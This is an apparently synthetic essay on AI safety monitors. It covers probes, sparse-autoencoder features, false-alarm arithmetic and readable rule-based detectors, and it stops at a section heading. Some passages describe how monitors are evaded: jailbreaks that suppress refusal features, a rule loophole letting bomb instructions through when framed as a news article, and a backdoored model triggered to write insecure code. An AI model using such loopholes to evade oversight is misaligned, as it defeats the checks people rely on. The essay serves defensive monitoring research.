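# Detection and explanation in safety monitors: should the method that flags an input also justify the flag?

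## What a monitor does and what an explanation of a flag can mean

A safety monitor scores the inputs, outputs or internal states of an AI system and flags those whose score passes a threshold. Companies that offer large language models to the public use monitors to find requests for help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Researchers also build monitors to predict when a model that acts on a user's behalf is about to do something unsafe. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work behind the monitors that Google DeepMind has put into the public versions of its Gemini model.

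A monitor flags an item to mark it for blocking, review or a closer check. People who act on flags usually want to know why the item was flagged, but methods that are easier to interpret often detect less well. A designer can require one method to do both jobs, or use one to raise the flag and another to explain it. The choice depends on how often flags are wrong and on what the explanation is meant to explain.

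### From score to flag

A monitor's detector is the part that produces the score. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) describes two common kinds. A developer can give a language model written instructions to look for a kind of harm and use its answer as the signal, or can train a small classifier on the numbers that the monitored model computes as it reads. The classifier is far cheaper because the monitored model has already computed the classifier's inputs. Kramár and colleagues note that checking every request with a second language model of similar ability could double the cost of a service.

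The detector assigns a score s(x) to an item x, and the monitor flags x when s(x) exceeds a threshold τ. Operators typically set τ using harmless examples. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which the operator first chooses a false positive budget, the share of harmless items that the monitor may flag. The operator then scores a set of harmless items and sets τ so that only this share of them score above it. The budget holds for traffic that resembles those items but can fail on other traffic. When Tehabsim and colleagues set a threshold for a 5% budget on a curated set of instructions, the same type of detector flagged 12% to 20% of harmless prompts from real chatbot users, depending on the language model.

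After a flag, the system may refuse the request, cut off the answer, or pass the item to a detector that uses more compute or to a human reviewer. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, treats stopping, escalating and calling a human as the decisions that an operator actually deploys. A user whose request is refused may appeal if the operator allows it. Engineers may study incorrect flags and repair the monitor. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, write about vehicles and robots and make a plan for such steps part of deployment. The plan covers the immediate action, an assessment of the alert's impact, and the correction of whatever caused it.

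### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose that 1,000,000 requests reach a model and 1,000 of them (0.1%) are harmful. The detector flags 95% of the harmful requests (its recall) and 1% of the harmless ones (its false positive rate). It therefore raises 950 true flags, and 9,990 false flags from the 999,000 harmless requests. Of the 10,940 flags, 8.7% are correct.

The general formula, with π for the share of requests that are harmful (the base rate), r for recall and f for the false positive rate, is:

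share of flags that are right = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors for language models, scores them with this formula at base rates chosen to match deployment. When harm is rare, false positives dominate the denominator. Raising recall in the example from 95% to 100% therefore lifts the share of correct flags only to 9.1%, while cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% lifts it to 49%. The base rate of 0.1% is an assumption, and a lower one would reduce the share of correct flags. With 100 harmful requests per million and the original recall and false positive rate, fewer than 1% of flags are correct.

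Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this argument to alarms about computer break-ins. He assumed an installation that writes 1,000,000 audit records a day, of which 20 come from intrusions. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson believed, but did not measure, that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore all of them. The same arithmetic also applies outside security. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests language models as citation checkers, and if 2% of entries were bad, about 24 of every 25 entries that GPT-5.1 flagged would be false alarms.

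Developers who deploy monitors therefore aim for false positive rates far below 1%. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, ran a monitor from the AI company Anthropic alongside live traffic and measured a flag rate of 0.05%. That is 500 flags per million exchanges, counting both correct and mistaken flags, compared with 10,940 in the example above. A low rate reduces the number of people a monitor wrongly stops, but someone still has to decide whether each flag is right, and an explanation is one of the few things that could help.

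### What AUROC measures

Researchers often summarise a detector in one number, the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from its strictest to its loosest setting. The area under it equals the chance that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one. In the version that Gao gives, ties count half:

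AUROC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻)

Here S⁺ is the score of a random harmful item and S⁻ the score of a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

The detector in the worked example has an AUROC of at least 0.94, because its recall is at least 95% at every false positive rate above 1% (0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 0.94). Yet fewer than 9% of its flags are right. The two figures differ so much because the AUROC compares one harmful item with one harmless item, while real traffic in the example has 999 harmless items for each harmful one. The AUROC formula does not include the base rate π. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) counts this as an advantage, since it allows a fair comparison between models that make errors at different rates. That is reasonable for ranking detectors, but the base rate is the most important number for working out how many reviewers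 a service needs.

Even if harmful and harmless items were equally common, the AUROC would still not show how well a monitor works at the threshold its operator chooses, because it averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator would choose. Tehabsim and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal numbers of Llama-2, an openly available language model, and tested it on twelve families of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Its mean AUROC was 0.950, but with the threshold set for a 1% false positive budget, it caught 36% of the attack prompts on average. Small changes in the threshold can also have a large effect. For another detector and one attack family, recall went from 11% to 100% as the false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

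Gao found a starker case with a monitor that predicted whether an agent would obey instructions planted in a tool's output. Its AUROC was 0.922, but at the 5% setting it detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Gao had required at least 40 such cases beforehand and so calls the test too small to settle the matter, though the result points in the same direction as the jailbreak results. To give the strict settings more weight, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, computes the area under the curve on a logarithmic scale, between false positive rates of 0.1% and 10%.

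### Activations, probes and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the activation and written h below.

A linear probe is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates:

score = w·h + c

The weights w and the constant c come from training on labelled examples. To score a whole prompt, developers often average over its tokens. Many also map the result to the range from 0 to 1, which leaves the order of the scores unchanged.

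Anyone with access to the probe can see all its weights, but the weights don't help a reader much. *GateWatch* (2026), which proposes a more readable monitor, points out that a probe's decisions are hard to interpret because it uses dense activation features. A single coordinate of h rarely corresponds to a concept we can name.

An experiment by Anthropic shows that a direction in a model's activations can detect dangerous prompts well even if nobody chose it for its meaning. The researchers used models they had trained to misbehave when a hidden trigger appeared in the prompt, for example by writing insecure code. They built a probe by recording the activations for the answers "yes" and "no" to the question "Are you a helpful AI?" and subtracting one from the other. The resulting direction separated prompts that would set off the bad behaviour from prompts that would not, with an AUROC of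 99.3%. They then tried 1,000 random directions. Most did poorly, but the best reached 95.3%. The researchers suspect that the training which inserted the trigger may have made it unusually easy to detect, so these figures may not carry over to other models.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to describe activations in readable parts. An SAE is a network that rebuilds each activation from a small number of directions, which it draws from a large learned dictionary:

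h = Σ fᵢdᵢ + b + error

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is that feature's strength in the current activation, and b is a constant vector. The dictionary has many more directions than the activation has coordinates (*SAFER*, 2025), but most of the strengths are zero for any one activation. Researchers give many features a short, plain-language label. The error is the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. A probe that takes h as input also receives the error, which no feature label describes.

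### Four things an explanation may be about

Zenity Labs, a security research group, has built a monitor that feeds each prompt to a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and runs a probe on the activations. If the probe's score passes 0.5, the monitor classifies the prompt as malicious. In *When benchmarks lie: evaluating malicious prompt classifiers*, the group tests the monitor on an invented prompt that uses role-play to get help building a bomb. The probe flags the prompt. A second classifier, which uses SAE features extracted from the same activations, then returns the labels of several features, including one for conversations in which AI assistants give incorrect, inconsistent or potentially harmful replies.

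Someone who asks why the monitor flagged this prompt could receive any of four answers.

| What the explanation is about | An answer for this prompt | How to check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The content of the input | The text asks for help with building a bomb, inside a role-play | Read the prompt |
| The internal state of the model | A feature labelled for bad assistant replies is active | See whether the feature is active on other texts that fit the label, and inactive on texts that do not |
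| The detector's decision | The weighted sum passed 0.5 because of particular parts of the activation | Change what the answer names and see whether the score moves |
| The rule that the input broke | The policy forbids help with making weapons | Compare the prompt with the policy |

The answers overlap, but none of them determines the others. The feature label is about an assistant's replies, but the monitor reads the prompt before there is a reply. The internal state is also that of the small model reading the prompt, which may not be the model the user was addressing.

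The detector's decision can even depend on something the rule does not cover. Suppose an engineer removes the role-play but keeps the request for bomb-making help, and the score drops below 0.5. The decision then depended on the role-play, which no policy forbids. The flag and the cited rule would both be correct, but the detector would miss the same request without the role-play. Tehabsim and colleagues found a comparable case, in which part of a detector's success came from formatting. The detector compares each prompt with a bank of stored examples, and three stray formatting artefacts had slipped into the malicious ones. These artefacts often ranked close to the prompts of one attack family. The more of them the bank contained, the better the detector ranked that family, and replacing them with ordinary malicious examples lowered the AUROC.

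Naming the right rule is also easier to test than giving the right reasons. *AdaGuard* (2026), a language model that checks text against a user-supplied policy, is scored on its verdict and on whether it identifies the broken rule. Its evaluation does not check whether its explanations are factually correct.

Which explanation is useful depends on what happens after the flag. A reviewer confirming the harm needs to know where in the item to look. A user appealing the flag needs to know which rule was applied. An engineer repairing the monitor needs to know what affected the score, and the policy won't help much with that.

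### Faithful, plausible and post-hoc explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities of explanations that people tend to confuse. An explanation is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, and faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its result. For a monitor, a faithful explanation identifies what the detector's decision depended on. An explanation can have either quality without the other; a full list of a probe's weights, for example, is faithful but will convince hardly anyone.

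Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the reverse case is a text generator that learns from explanations written by people and then attaches explanations to another model's decisions. Its training favours text that a person would write, and nothing guarantees that the text matches how the other model reached its decision. Such an explanation is post-hoc, meaning that something other than the decision rule produces it after the decision. Post-hoc explanations can be faithful, but they need evidence because they are not tied to the decision by design. The engineer who deletes the role-play and watches the score fall also explains the flag afterwards, and has good evidence of this kind. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that where an explanation has legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst outcome.

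When a monitor flags an input, an explanation can be faithful to the model's process or to the detector's. A list of active SAE features may describe the model's state accurately but leave out what the probe used. A reader who takes that list as the reason for the flag would then be mistaken.

Faithfulness comes in degrees, and a test of it must be one that the explanation could fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this point about systems that turn activations into text. It cites earlier work in which some explanation methods gave the same output after researchers randomised the model's weights, which means those methods cannot be explaining the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that nobody can observe a language model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests, whose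 conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Faithfulness is easier to test for a linear probe, because its rule is a single line of arithmetic that anyone can rerun on a changed input. The hard part is putting that arithmetic into words.

Designers have used three designs for monitors that explain their flags. The first is a single readable detector whose rule serves as the explanation. *ConceptGuard* (2025), for example, blocks a prompt when a linear classifier on selected SAE features gives a score above zero. The second keeps an accurate detector and adds a separate explainer. In *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?*, Rahman flags prompts with a probe on raw activations and describes the flagged prompts with SAE features. The third uses a filter that takes little compute to pass suspicious items to a reasoning classifier, a language model that reads the item and the policy,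 writes out its reasoning and gives its own verdict.

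## The case for one readable detector

Supporters of a single readable detector argue that its explanations cannot be unfaithful, because it doesn't rely on a second method to describe its decisions.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues for this position in criminal justice and healthcare. Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if its owner keeps it secret. Designers restrict the form of an interpretable model so that people can use it, for example by making it a short list of rules. The right restriction depends on the field. For tables of data, Rudin favours models with few variables, because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once.

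### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Many explanation methods build a second, simpler model that reproduces most of the black box's behaviour. Rudin's argument against them has five steps:

1. If the second model matched the black box perfectly, it would be equal to it, and nobody would need the black box.
2. An explanation that is simpler than the black box is therefore inaccurate for some inputs.
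3. People who receive an explanation cannot tell whether it is one of the inaccurate ones, so they cannot rely on it.
4. An interpretable model often predicts as well as a black box.
5. Designers should therefore use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions.

Rudin illustrates the problem of trust with an explanation model that agrees with the black box 90% of the time. The explanation model is wrong in a tenth of cases, and nobody knows which ones. A high rate of agreement can be even less informative for a safety monitor. Suppose a detector flags 0.05% of traffic, the rate Anthropic measured for one of its monitors. A simplified copy that never flags anything would agree with the detector on 99.95% of items but explain none of the detector's flags.

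Two models can also give nearly the same outputs while using different information. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary model that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS, found that the simple model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not use race at all. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race can reproduce the predictions of a model that uses only age and criminal history.

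Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, but her claim applies mainly to structured data whose variables have a natural meaning, such as a person's age. A model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts re-arrest as well as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 factors. Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpretable results helped her team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

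*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) repeats the demand for an interpretable model that is as accurate as the black box, and adds that most people never try to build one. That criticism could also apply to monitors. But language model monitors start from text or activations, which have no ready-made variables such as age, and Rudin's evidence does not cover such inputs. Support for readable monitors therefore has to come from experiments on monitors.

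### Can a partial explanation be good enough?

An explanation can leave things out and still be true, so the claim that a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere is open to challenge. An engineer who deletes the role-play from a flagged prompt and sees the score fall learns almost nothing about the rest of the detector. But the finding explains only that flag, so it doesn't have to match the detector on any other prompt. Rudin's argument is strongest against explanations that are supposed to reproduce the whole model.

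Rudin concedes that many explanation methods produce useful summaries of a model's predictions, and objects mainly to calling them explanations. For example, a summary could show an engineer that a monitor flags prompts in one language far more often than in others. The engineer would then know where to look for a fault, but not how the monitor computes its score.

The harm from a wrong explanation also depends on whether the reader can detect the error. A reviewer who is told that a particular paragraph asks for weapons can read it and see whether it does. A suspended user who is told only that "suspicious intent" raised the score has no way to check that.

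A partial explanation can omit so much that it is useless. Rudin gives the example of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that a classifier attends to. For one photograph, the maps of the evidence for a Siberian husky and for a transverse flute looked essentially the same. A reader who saw only the husky map might have found it convincing. A useful explanation should differ when the decision differs, and someone has to test whether it does. Rudin adds that engineers who use a separate explanation model have two models to troubleshoot. A readable detector would avoid both this testing and the extra troubleshooting, provided that it also detects well.

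### How GateWatch builds a rule

*GateWatch*, by Firas Spanioli and Yaniv David of the Technion in Israel, is an attempt to build such a detector from SAE features. Each detector is a small Boolean rule, meaning a formula that combines yes/no inputs using AND, OR, NOT and XOR. (XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.)

The software runs labelled examples, such as messages marked as spam or not spam, through a language model and its SAEs. A feature fires on a token when its strength exceeds a threshold supplied with the SAE. For each feature, the software records three yes/no values, or bits: whether the feature fired on the last token, on any token, and on at least two tokens. Spanioli and David used Gemma-2-9B, an openly available Google model with 42 layers. Each layer has about 16,000 features, so each text produces about two million bits.

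No one could read a rule with two million inputs, so the software ranks the bits by how differently they behave in the two classes:

rⱼ = |P(bⱼ = 1 | y = 1) − P(bⱼ = 1 | y = 0)|

Here bⱼ is bit j, and y is 1 for spam and 0 for other messages. A bit that is on in 60% of spam messages and 5% of other messages gets a score of 0.55. The software keeps the K bits with the highest scores and tries several values of K. Because it scores each bit separately, it can discard two bits that are useful only together.

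The software then builds candidate rules in three ways. The first method, Compile, fits a weighted sum of the selected bits and rounds the weights to whole numbers. A tool from computer chip design converts the sum into an exactly equivalent circuit, which can have thousands of logic gates. Compile then shrinks the circuit by replacing a gate's output with a constant or with one of the gate's inputs. It chooses the replacements that reduce accuracy on held-out examples the least, and simplifies the circuit after each round. In one illustration, a single replacement reduces a circuit from seven gates to one.

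Search, the second method, tries many formulas directly and favours short ones. The third, Train, uses a small network in which each node starts as a mixture of all 16 logic functions of two inputs. Training adjusts the mixture, and the software then keeps only the function with the largest weight at each node.

A gate budget limits the size of the final rule. Spanioli and David set the budget at five or ten two-input gates, so NOT, which has only one input, does not count. The software selects the candidate rule within the budget that is most accurate on held-out examples.

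### A worked rule

A hypothetical monitor could use the rule (A or B) and not C, which has two gates. Each bit is on if its feature fired anywhere in the prompt. A's feature is for making explosives, B's is for buying illegal guns, and C's is for news reporting.

| Prompt | A | B | C | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I make a pipe bomb? | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Where can I buy a gun without a licence? | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
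| How do I make sourdough bread? | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Summarise this article about a man who built a pipe bomb. | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Write a news article that explains how to make a pipe bomb. | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |

For the first prompt, the calculation is (1 or 0) and not 0, which gives 1. The flag depended on A being on and C being off, because switching either one removes the flag, while switching B changes nothing. A reviewer can therefore derive the exact reason for any flag from the rule and three bits.

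The rule also has a loophole. The last prompt asks for bomb instructions in the form of a news article, so C is on and the monitor lets it through. An engineer can find this loophole by reading the rule, before any attacker uses it. A linear probe on Gemma-2-9B could have the same loophole, but it would be spread over 3,584 weights.

### How accurate the rules are

Spanioli and David compared their rules with other detectors on 24 classification tasks, including spam, toxicity, clickbait and paraphrase. The five-gate rules in this table come from Search, which gave the best average results. The SAE probe is a linear classifier that can use all the SAE features of one layer. For the activation probe, the researchers chose the best of five classifiers on raw activations for each task.

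| Detector | Information available | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Five-gate rule | Layer 20, last token | 74.02% |
| Five-gate rule | All layers, last token | 78.54% |
| Five-gate rule | All layers, all tokens | 80.49% |
| SAE probe | Layer 20, last token | 81.66% |
| Best activation probe | Layer 20, last token | 83.84% |

With access to all layers and tokens, the rules scored 1.17 points below the SAE probe while using an average of 3.8 features and 3.5 gates. This difference could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.6 points worse to 1.3 points better. But the SAE probe used only one layer and token. When Spanioli and David restricted the rules to that layer and token, the rules fell 7.64 points behind.

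The best activation probe scored 3.35 points higher than the rules even though it used only one token from one layer. Spanioli and David did not measure the accuracy of activation probes with access to every layer and token, so using readable rules may lose more than 3.35 points.

The loss seems to come from using so few features, not from the logical form of the rules. When the researchers trained four other kinds of classifier on the features that the Search rules had selected, average accuracy stayed between 80.39% and 80.61%. Two texts with opposite labels can have the same bits, and then no classifier can get both right. In an earlier analysis of a task that identifies sad tweets, when the software kept eight bits, 95% of the examples had a bit pattern that occurred with both labels. With 128 bits, this share fell to 0.2%, but a rule with 128 inputs is hard to read.

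The gap between the rules and the SAE probe also varied with the type of task. On 13 tasks where the label depends on which concepts appear in a text, the rules beat the probe by an average of 2.57 points. On 11 tasks that require comparing sentences or concepts, they trailed by 5.58 points. Detecting requests for weapons may resemble the first group, while checking whether an agent's action contradicts its instructions probably resembles the second, since it requires comparing the two.

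The test sets are a weak guide to safety monitoring. For toxicity, the task closest to it, the rule scored 88.89% and the best activation probe 87.00%, but the test contained only 99 texts. The rules matched or beat the SAE probe on ten of the 24 tasks, but in one of the ten, detecting AI-generated text, 98.8% of the examples belonged to one class. A detector that always chose that class would score about the same as the rule, which scored 98.84%.

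Average accuracy also doesn't show whether a rule can reach the low false positive rates that operators need. A GateWatch rule outputs yes or no instead of a score. An operator who gets too many false alarms therefore cannot raise the threshold τ, and would have to change the thresholds at which features fire or build a stricter rule.

### Finding shortcuts by reading the rules

Readable rules could also help engineers find shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the labels in a dataset for reasons unrelated to the task. A detector that relies on a shortcut can do well in tests and fail in use. *GateWatch* claims that its rules reveal such shortcuts, but the discussion of example rules that it cites for this claim does not identify any.

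Some of the rules look suspicious. The spam rule, which is 96.80% accurate, flags a message only if a media-handling feature fires, although spam need not involve media. Another rule judges whether a sentence is grammatical. Its inputs include one feature labelled as concerning growth, financial performance and scientific findings, and another labelled as concerning legal terms and evidence. Neither has an obvious connection with grammar. The datasets may contain shortcuts, or the feature labels may be wrong. Reading a rule can prompt an engineer to investigate, but it can't show which explanation is right.

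### ConceptGuard and Safe-SAIL

ConceptGuard applies the same idea directly to harmful prompts. In the first version of that work, *LLMSymGuard*, Aswal and Hudelot (2025) trained an SAE on the first layer of a small Llama model using 1,500 harmful prompts. Of the SAE's 8,192 features, 473 were active often enough to study. Most of these responded to stop words, punctuation or boilerplate, including one that fired on the word "here" in a phrase the researchers had added to every prompt. They used the remaining 134 features, which had meaningful content, to write blocking rules.

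The simplest rule blocked a prompt if any of the 134 features fired strongly. It caught 92.8% of harmful prompts but also blocked 91.2% of harmless ones. The best rule, which required at least eight features to fire on the same token, caught 78.8% of harmful prompts and blocked 21.6% of harmless ones. Llama-Guard-3-1B, a language model trained to classify unsafe content, caught 39.2% of harmful prompts and blocked none of the 250 harmless ones. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, about one in 275 flags from the best readable rule would be correct.

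A reviewer may also be unable to tell from the best rule which kind of harm it detected. The reviewer can verify that eight features fired on a word, but all 134 features fired strongly on prompts from more than one category of harm, and 131 of them fired on "Illegal and Dangerous Activities". Aswal and Hudelot acknowledge that this overlap makes it harder to write unambiguous safety rules.

*Safe-SAIL* (Weng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) provides labelled features that a readable detector could use, but no rule for raising a flag. The researchers labelled 1,758 features of a small Qwen model that relate to pornography, politics, violence or terror. To find them, they paired each sensitive query with a version worded as similarly as possible but without the sensitive concept, then selected features that fired mostly on the sensitive versions. A reasoning model wrote a label for each feature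 from examples of text on which the feature fired. The accompanying tool shows the labels of the strongest safety features at each token of a query the user enters.

One of their tests shows how a rule built from such features could miss harmful content. Three features responded strongly to the addresses of most pornographic websites in a set of 20, but barely responded to onlyfans.com, which the model consistently classed as adult. The model may have used other features that the researchers had not found.

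### A rule is only as readable as its labels

The inputs to all these rules are numbered directions in a model's activation space. A faithful account of one input to GateWatch's spam rule is "Feature 10512 in layer 39 fired on the last token", which means nothing to a reviewer. A reviewer can easily understand "The text contains a promotional offer for insurance", but this is a language model's description of what the feature responds to. GateWatch takes such descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public website for SAE features, after it has chosen the rule.

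Rudin's argument therefore applies to the labels. A label is a simple, post-hoc description of a more complicated object, and it will be wrong for some inputs. A reviewer can then read a false description of a rule whose logic is exact. Spanioli and David acknowledge that the labels are sometimes vague and occasionally wrong. They have not tested whether people understand their rules more reliably than a list of a linear probe's largest weights.

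Weng and colleagues measured label quality by giving a language model each label, asking it to predict where the feature would fire, and correlating the predictions with the feature's actual activity. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. For the same features, the average was 0.33 for labels written by DeepSeek-R1, 0.29 for those by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.19 for those by QwQ-32B, so label quality depended on which model wrote the labels.

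Human reviewers have also found many poor labels. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to assess 16,384 SAE features from one layer of Gemma-2-9B, the model that GateWatch uses. Each expert gave a final verdict on about 100 features, and a classifier extended the verdicts to the rest. Across the three sessions, between 45% and 51% of the features were rated as well explained. These percentages are rough because the classifier's verdicts often disagreed with reference judgements that the researchers made later. Automatic quality scores, used alone, passed 58% of the features that responded to no coherent pattern, so they could not replace the experts.

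If half of all labels were right and the errors were independent, a rule with four features would have four correct labels only one time in 16. The real figure for GateWatch is probably better, since its software selects features that distinguish two classes of text. But a feature can distinguish the classes and still have a misleading label. One feature in the DECODE study fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "static", but not on "state", which had a feature of its own. Each label looked accurate on its own, and an expert noticed the exception only by comparing the two.

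Supporters of readable detectors can reply that the labels in a short rule are practical to check. An operator can inspect four features before deployment, and the results apply to every flag the rule raises. A separate explainer that writes a new explanation for each flag can make a new mistake each time. In the study by Kim and colleagues, experts took about a minute to judge a feature, and the combined verdicts of all three were closer to the reference judgements than any single expert's.

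However, most of the failures in the experts' sessions came from features with no coherent pattern, and a better label cannot fix those. The operator would have to exclude such features from the rule, and Spanioli and David have not measured how much accuracy their rules would lose if they were limited to features that people had checked.

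## The case for detecting with one method and explaining with another

When a separate method explains the flags, the detector does not need features with good labels. It can use any information that improves its accuracy, including directions that nobody can name, and the explainer describes the flagged items afterwards. Supporters of this design argue that detection and explanation are different tasks that require different resources and have different measures of success.

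A detector has to score every request, often before the user sees an answer, and designers judge it by its recall at a low false positive rate. An explainer handles only the flagged requests and can take longer, but its output should be true and useful to its reader. Paulo and Belrose (2026) note in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* that researchers usually judge SAE labels with the kind of prediction test that Weng and colleagues used. A label can pass that test even if its feature is useless for finding harmful prompts.

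The most useful features may also be hard to describe. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) examines 25 features that an earlier method had selected for defending a DeepSeek model against jailbreaks. The defence steers the model by changing its activations along the features' directions while it runs. Of the 25 features, 21 were tied to a token's position and four to content. Steering with the position features substantially improved the defence against an unfamiliar jailbreak, while steering with the content features barely changed it. This experiment tested steering rather than detection, but a detector limited to features with meaningful labels could lose useful information in the same way.

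The design needs two components, so it is worth using only if the less readable detector performs better. Rahman found that it did on all four models tested. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind also found that probes on raw activations detected harmful intent almost perfectly, even with new jailbreaks, and reported negative results for SAEs. However, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, got better results from SAE features than from raw activations on safety classification tasks.

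### How InterpGuard works

Rahman's proposal for combining the two methods is called InterpGuard. It appears in a 2026 preprint with a single author, and works as follows:

1. The language model reads the prompt and computes its activations as usual.
2. A linear probe turns the raw activations into a score.
3. If the score is below the threshold, the monitor does nothing more.
4. If the score is above the threshold, the monitor flags the prompt and passes its activations through an SAE.
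5. The monitor ranks the SAE features by strength and keeps the strongest.
6. It looks up their labels on Neuronpedia and shows them to the reader.

The SAE doesn't affect the flag, so a bad label can mislead a reviewer but cannot cause a missed attack. The probe had an AUROC of 0.957 on held-out jailbreak datasets, but AUROC doesn't measure how many attacks it would catch at a strict threshold. The Llama-2 detector that Tehabsim and colleagues tested had a similar AUROC and missed most attacks at a strict threshold.

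### What the labels tell a reviewer

Rahman reports that the ten strongest features included a safety concept for 98% of harmful samples. To tell correct flags from mistaken ones, a reviewer also needs to know how often the same concepts appear when the probe flags a harmless prompt, which Rahman does not report.

Suppose that half of a monitor's flags are correct and that a safety concept appears in 98% of the correct ones. If the concept also appears in 90% of the mistaken flags, seeing it raises the chance that a flag is correct from 50% to only 52%. If it appears in 10% of the mistaken flags, the chance rises to 91%. We therefore can't tell from the 98% figure alone whether the explanation is very informative or nearly worthless.

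The rate is likely to be high among mistaken flags. A probe is most likely to flag a harmless prompt, such as a nurse's question about overdoses, when it resembles a harmful one. SAE features respond to discussion of a topic as well as to real instances of it. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) describes a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that is active both for abstract discussion of security vulnerabilities and for code that contains one. The researchers are cautiously optimistic about this, since features learned from discussions of a danger might also detect the danger itself. But a reviewer may not be able to tell from the label whether a prompt discusses an attack or attempts one.

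A list of ten labels also has ten chances to include a safety concept. If 10% of features counted as safety concepts and the monitor picked ten at random, 65% of lists would contain at least one. If 32% counted, 98% of lists would. The strongest features are not a random sample, so this calculation doesn't estimate InterpGuard's baseline, but it shows why the result depends on how broad the definition of a safety concept is.

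Nor does the 98% show that the probe used the concepts on the list. Replacing the activation h in the probe's formula with the SAE's description of it gives:

score = Σ fᵢ(w·dᵢ) + w·b + w·error + c

Feature i adds fᵢ(w·dᵢ) to the score, which is its strength times the weight the probe gives its direction. InterpGuard ranks features by strength alone, so it would list a feature with strength 10 and weight 0.1, which adds 1 to the score, above a feature with strength 2 and weight 3, which adds 6. An engineer could rank features by their contributions instead with almost no extra work, but the term w·error would still have no label, and it could be large.

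A list of strong features can also miss the ones a jailbreak has suppressed. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) reports that jailbreaks can succeed by suppressing the features that a model's refusals depend on. A suppressed feature is weak, so a ranking by strength will leave it out even when its absence is the most important fact about the prompt.

### Known and unknown concepts

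Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that SAEs are better at discovering unknown concepts than at acting on known ones, which is a more general reason to use them for explanation. They call a concept known if someone can specify it before the work starts, as in "Does this text mention dogs?" A concept is unknown if it is the answer the researcher is looking for, as in "Which concepts in a headline predict how many people will click on it?"

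The negative results Peng and colleagues review concern known concepts. In one study of 113 classification tasks, classifiers on SAE features did not outperform classifiers on the raw activations of Gemma-2-9B. In another study, with 500 concepts, four other methods beat the SAE, including asking a language model whether the concept was present. Peng and colleagues explain that classifiers using an SAE's reconstruction are at a disadvantage because it contains less information than the original activation.

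SAEs did better at showing which concepts mattered. One group trained an SAE on numerical representations of headlines and selected the features that predicted engagement. A language model then labelled those features, and the group used the labels as hypotheses. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives, including asking a language model to suggest them.

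The researchers can check each hypothesis without the SAE by marking which headlines contain the concept and seeing whether those headlines get more clicks. This check can expose an unreliable feature, which limits the harm the feature does. In a detector, an unreliable feature leads directly to missed attacks and false alarms.

This distinction fits a safety monitor fairly well. The policy names the harm in advance, so the concept to detect is known. But engineers often don't know why a probe keeps flagging harmless prompts. They could collect a month of mistaken flags and look for SAE features that are more common in those prompts than in other harmless ones. They could then rewrite some of the prompts to remove the suspected concept and see whether their scores fall. If the probe were reacting to role-play, for example, this procedure would probably reveal it.

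InterpGuard omits the parts of this procedure that make discovery reliable. It explains each prompt without comparing it to others, and it doesn't test the concepts it lists. Peng and colleagues' argument therefore supports using SAEs to study many flags together more than it supports using them to justify a single flag.

Their argument also allows for a single readable detector. Among other uses for SAEs, they propose finding concepts from which to build an inherently interpretable model, the kind of model Rudin recommends. They acknowledge that SAEs may still prove useful for known concepts, and cite some encouraging results.

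### The cost of explaining every item

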